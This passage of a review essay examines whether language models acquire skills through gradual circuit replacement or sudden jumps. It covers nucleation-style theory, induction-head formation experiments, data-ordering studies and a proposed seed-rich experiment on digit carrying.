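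*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) avoids that difficulty. The researchers used only the base model's internal states to calculate a direction associated with backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's internal states made it backtrack about as well as a direction calculated from the reasoning model itself, but adding it to the base model's states did not make that model backtrack. The base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and later training connected it to the behaviour.

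## What evidence would tell gradual replacement from sudden change?

Smooth loss curves and jumps in test scores each fit several of the rival answers, so neither can show which one is right. Five other measurements could better distinguish between them. Supporters of the rival answers have rarely made predictions this specific, so many entries in the table are inferences.

| Measurement | Gradual replacement | One sudden change | Many small jumps | Accumulating heuristics |
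|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal progress before a score rises | Builds up over a long part of the run | Little before the change | Little for any skill before its jump | Rules and scores grow together |
| Spread of results across seeds | Runs differ by degree | Two clusters, with the same runs ahead on every task | Two clusters per skill, with different runs ahead on different skills | Runs differ by degree |
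| Width of the transition as models grow | Stays broad | Narrows | Narrow for each skill at every size | Stays broad |
| Damage from ablating the supposed memorising part at successive checkpoints | Shrinks slowly | Drops once, for all tasks | Drops in a step, at a different time for each skill | Persists |
| Transfer to tasks that share a micro-skill | Grows steadily | Appears at once, even in reasoning tasks that don't share it | Appears at once, only in tasks that share it | Limited to cases that a shared rule covers |

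Smooth improvement without discrete mechanisms has no column because its weaker form differs from gradual replacement mainly in not requiring displacement.

Measuring progress inside the model helps to distinguish gradual replacement from many small jumps. If a circuit strengthens for thousands of training steps before the model's score changes, the model did not acquire the skill all at once. Restricted and excluded loss revealed this kind of progress in modular addition. But such progress doesn't show that a circuit replaced memorised patterns, because networks trained on sparse parity also made it when they had no memorised patterns to replace.

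Researchers can distinguish one sudden change from many small jumps by comparing training runs with different random seeds. Both could produce clusters of successes and failures like those Zhao and colleagues found. But if a single change makes a model able to reason, runs in which it has happened should do better on every reasoning task than runs in which it hasn't. If each skill has its own jump, one run might chain facts but fail to carry digits, while another does the reverse. Researchers therefore have to test several skills in every run.

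Comparing models of different sizes would distinguish one sudden change from gradual replacement, because only a sudden change should get sharper as models get larger. Sharpness can be measured by how much training it takes for a score to make most of its improvement, for example from 10% to 90% of the total rise. The test comes from physics, where a true phase transition gets sharper as the system gets larger. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) applies it to noise instead of training time, using networks whose accuracy collapses when researchers add noise. The collapse happens over a narrower range of noise in larger networks.

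The transition can also move as models grow. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) rescales the horizontal axis to handle a similar shift, so that the curves for artificial languages of different sizes meet at the transition. Researchers also have to measure the transition's width in each run before averaging. If five runs each improve within 1,000 steps, but do so at points spread from step 10,000 to step 50,000, their average takes about 40,000 steps to rise.

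Ablation at successive checkpoints can distinguish gradual replacement from accumulating heuristics. If heuristics accumulate, removing what the model learned first will still hurt the model's performance at the end of training, whereas under gradual replacement it will not.

Testing whether improvement on one task transfers to others can distinguish shared circuits from a general ability to reason. If a model gets better at carrying digits, it should improve at both sums and date calculations but not at puzzles about family relationships, whereas a general ability to reason would help with all three.

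### Must a circuit's parts come together at once?

In *The Kinetics of Training* (July 2026), the independent researcher Dong tries to test directly whether all the parts of a circuit must form in the same attempt, or whether training can store them one by one.

The difference affects how long a circuit takes to form. Suppose each part has a one in ten chance of being right in any attempt. A circuit with three parts takes 1,000 attempts on average if all the parts must be right at once, but 30 if the network finds them one after another and keeps each one. Adding a fourth part raises these averages to 10,000 and 40.

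Dong borrows the idea of nucleation, the way crystals start to form in a cooling liquid. Small clusters keep dissolving until one happens to get large enough to grow. The proposed rate at which a circuit forms is

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and ν is how often training produces a new arrangement. σ(c) depends on c, the share of the training text that rewards the circuit. K is the number of parts in the circuit, β is the penalty for each part, and D is the rate at which training destroys what has formed. Nucleation is "driven" when the training data, rather than random noise, causes it.

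Dong defines a circuit as a set of parts that are all necessary for a capability. Each part is a function that an attention head performs. To count the parts, Dong switches off one head at a time soon after the capability appears and records which removals destroy it. The formation time is when a normalised score first passes 0.5.

The main experiment used two-layer transformers and a version of the parity task with two to five relevant bits. Dong first trained networks on smaller parities, adding one bit at a time, so that they already had some of the parts, then timed how long they took to learn the full task. With three parts missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit.

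So the wait seemed to depend on the number of missing parts rather than the total number. This would also be true if parts were assembled one by one, because parts already in place need no further search. Joint alignment and one-by-one assembly differ in how much each additional missing part would lengthen the wait. One-by-one assembly at a constant rate would add the same amount of time for each part. Dong reports that the increases were unequal, and that adding a part in a related parity experiment multiplied the time by at least 11. This supports joint alignment, but the timings are imprecise, and the 95% interval for each of the three medians above includes the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

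The choice of task also favours the result, because a network gets no reward for a partial solution to parity. Dong proves this and treats it as a strength. This property makes parity a clean case of joint alignment, but the proof doesn't show whether language has it too. A second set of experiments used sums instead of parity, and networks that were supposed to need three or more parts found a two-part shortcut. Dong discovered this and withdrew the affected estimates of the cost per part.

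Dong switched off parts of circuits in three Pythia language models at checkpoints between 1,000 and 16,000 training steps. In 32 cases, the model had the capability and needed at least two attention heads for it. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left 100%. If each part contributed an equal share, between 50% and 83% would have remained. All 32 cases fell below this equal-share prediction, but only 22 met a stricter criterion that Dong had set in advance.

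This is much weaker evidence of sudden change than it appears from the numbers. Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it destroyed the capability, so the selection largely guaranteed a big loss. And a circuit that needs all its parts to work could still have formed one part at a time.

The most impressive result is Dong's forecast of when the induction circuit forms. In five Pythia models, it formed at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. Dong used that ratio, unchanged, to predict the timing in six other models, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on text without duplicates, so the test was not very demanding, but the result does show that the timing is predictable. It doesn't show joint alignment, because once the previous-token head exists, only one part of this two-part circuit is missing. Dong accepts that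 parts that are useful on their own form early, and applies the joint requirement only to the last and slowest step.

The physical version of the theory also assumes that, before a circuit forms, training explores the available states so thoroughly that the chance of success no longer depends on where it started. Dong states this assumption openly. Mathematicians call this property mixing, and nobody has proved it for transformers. Results from learning theory support the exponential difficulty of parity-like tasks without this assumption, but they don't cover circuits in real language models.

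If Dong is right, circuits whose parts are useless alone should form in jumps, which fits the many-jumps answer. The theory allows circuits to form gradually if their parts are useful alone. The experiments don't measure which kind is more common in reasoning.

### Changing when circuits form

Watching a circuit appear can't show what caused it. Researchers can learn more by changing the training setup and checking whether the circuit appears earlier or later. They did this in the smeared-key experiment by altering the network's design, and in newer studies by altering the training text.

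Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text to produce an induction circuit in a 70-million-parameter model. The circuit formed in none of 12 runs when these passages made up 26% of the text or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. After 3,600 steps on plain text, the model could no longer form the circuit at a share that had worked earlier, although its loss on new text had fallen smoothly. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they copy restored it in none. These short runs processed far less text than pretraining does, but they show that a model can become unable to learn a circuit even while its loss falls smoothly.

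In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training passage contributed to a particular attention head. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the text, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those passages made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random passages had little effect. The influential passages were highly repetitive and included LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters.

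The influential passages were spread evenly through the training text, and those from earlier or later in training also worked when swapped in during the transition. The researchers conclude that induction heads develop by "steady accumulation" until they reach a threshold. But an even supply of useful text doesn't show that the circuit grows evenly. Under Dong's theory, the same text would steadily provide repeated attempts to form the circuit, one of which eventually succeeds.

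The study provides some evidence of reuse. Passages chosen for one induction head also affected the others, and the models' ability to use earlier text rose and fell with the heads. But repetitive text could directly improve both the heads and this ability, and the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out such causes.

A stronger circuit doesn't always make a model more capable. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, while keeping computation the same. Induction activity appeared in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but their ability to learn from examples in a prompt did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, models trained only on natural text did best on 19 tests that required inferring a simple rule, such as capitalising a word. Removing their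 strongest induction heads lowered those scores by 19.5%, compared with 8.7 to 14.5% for the models trained with copying exercises. So training only on natural text made performance depend more on these heads. Part of the difference may be because the exercises replaced some of the natural text.

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the order of the text. Early in training, one model saw 1.2 billion tokens of selected examples arranged to help it form an induction-like path. This model reached the other's final loss after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead to the end, long after the special ordering had stopped.

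In a separate experiment with 350-million-parameter models, they followed the early ordering with two further stages. One taught facts, and the other taught the model when to answer from memory and when to answer from a supplied text. To pass the final test on a fact, the model had to do both correctly:

| Training | Pairs of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.26% |
| Without the early ordering | 3.39% |
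| Facts stage taught other facts | 1.41% |
| Last stage without paired examples | 3.18% |
| Ordinary training throughout | 0.99% |

These results suggest that the early path helped the model learn later material, as we would expect of a reusable circuit. But the early ordering accounts for only about 36 more correct pairs out of 1,920, and each version had only one run. In a related experiment, the gains from paired teaching did not carry over reliably to questions with new wording. The researchers didn't switch off the early path to see whether the later gains depended on it.

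The best evidence of transfer comes from training on logic before language. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) wrote 247 patterns of valid inference, such as deriving Q from P and "if P then Q". They used these to generate 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations and trained a transformer to predict the next step of each. They then discarded the parts of the model specific to logical symbols, kept the attention and MLP weights, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

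The model reached 80% average accuracy on 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. It finished at 87.4%, while the other model finished at 77.3%. It predicted text only slightly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.07 compared with 11.18. Not every kind of early training helps, since a model first trained on sorting and other simple procedures finished at only 76.8% accuracy.

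Facts about the world can't explain this gain, because the derivations contained none. The researchers also renamed the symbols many times, so remembering particular strings would have helped little. Something in the attention and MLP weights must have carried over. It might have been a set of reusable circuits, or a generally better starting point for learning, since the logic-trained model also had more compact internal representations. Researchers could test which it was by finding the circuits the model uses for derivations and switching them off after language training. The accuracy figures may also somewhat overstate performance, because the study kept only tasks on which at least one of the models reached 80%.

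### Why a decisive test is hard

Researchers don't agree on what a mechanism is or when one counts as new. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for two circuits that could each complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They penalised the second search for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit contained less than 4% of the model's connections and gave the right answer every time with all other connections switched off, yet they shared only 96 connections out of 2,351 in total. If a task can have several circuits, a researcher who sees one appear can't assume that the model had no earlier way to do the task.

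A circuit that works in isolation may also differ from what the intact model relies on. Removing either of the two circuits reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than choosing a name at random, even though over 90% of the other circuit's connections remained.

Circuits also form in different places in different runs. A small transformer with three layers and one head in each has three possible induction circuits. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the starting weights influenced which one the model learned. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) compared the top three internal channels that carry attention sinks in each of three runs of Pythia-410M, and found that no two runs shared a channel. Researchers therefore have to match circuits across runs by function instead of location.

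Methods for finding circuits add further uncertainty. Li and Subramani compared two such methods and found that the two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36.

Public checkpoints and seeds are also scarce. *PolyPythias* (2025) released about 7,000 checkpoints and added nine runs to the original at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size. That may be plenty for studying induction heads, which started to form at very consistent times across three seeds in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Ten seeds are too few for studying skills that some runs never learn. If each run has a 10% chance of failing to learn a skill, there is a 35% chance that all ten will learn it.

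### A worked design

Carrying a digit would be a good micro-skill to study, because several tasks need it and every answer is easy to check. Each model would train on 10 billion tokens, with 99% ordinary text and 1% short arithmetic texts of four kinds:

- sums of two four-digit numbers
- anniversaries, such as the year in which a company founded in 1847 turned 76
- the number after a given one, such as 4000 after 3999
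- comparisons of two numbers, which require no carrying

There are 81 million possible sums, so most would appear once or not at all. But 4,000 sums with true answers and 1,000 with false answers would appear about 200 times each. A model can answer the repeated true sums from memory or by calculation, so they would show whether calculation replaces memory. The false answers would test whether a method for removing memorised material works, because a model can reproduce them only by memorising them.

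At each checkpoint, researchers would remove the supposed memorising part, for example with the curvature method that Merullo and colleagues used on memorised passages. They would tune the method on half of the false answers and test it on the other half. A successful removal should destroy the false answers but leave performance on unseen sums intact. The second condition may be hard to meet, since small networks can store false answers in the same neurons they use for adding. The main measurement is the survival rate, the share of repeated true sums that the model still gets right after the removal.

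| Model size (parameters) | Runs with different seeds |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 50 |
| 60 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 50 |
| 400 million | 20 |

With 50 runs, the chance of missing a failure that affects one run in ten falls to 0.5%. Each run would save 500 evenly spaced checkpoints, so a change that took 2% of training would span ten of them. Another 20 runs would train the 160-million-parameter model with every sum that needs a carry replaced by one that doesn't. If tasks share a carrying circuit, these models should learn to carry when calculating anniversaries later than models trained with the original sums, even though the anniversary texts are the same.

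All 190 runs would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Chen, Cheng and colleagues used more than that for their two 100-billion-token runs.

Researchers would have to fix the list of skills and define "sudden" before training. Without a fixed list, anyone could redescribe a half-learned skill as two smaller ones. The same problem makes Michaud's theory hard to refute. A reasonable rule is that a change is sudden if a single run makes 80% of its improvement on a continuous score within 2% of training, and gradual if this takes more than 20% of training. Anything in between would count for neither side. Two different methods should also agree on which components carry out each skill.

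| Answer | Results that would count for it |
|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | The survival rate climbs gradually in most runs, while removing the carrying circuit does increasing damage to all three tasks that need it but little to comparisons |
| One sudden change | All four tasks improve within the same 2% of a run, and this period gets shorter in larger models |
| Many small jumps | Carrying appears suddenly in all three tasks that need it, other skills appear suddenly at other times, and few runs stop halfway |
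| Accumulating heuristics | The rules a model used a tenth of the way through training are still necessary at the end, and removing any one group of neurons affects only some of the sums that need a carry |

If the models learned to add before they had memorised the repeated sums, there would be no memorised answers to replace, which would count against replacement for this skill. The results could also be mixed, with a circuit that formed suddenly but replaced memorised answers gradually. In that case, carrying would appear suddenly, while the survival rate would climb slowly as the model stopped relying on memory for different sums at different times. Repeating the study with two-hop questions would show whether the result was specific to arithmetic.
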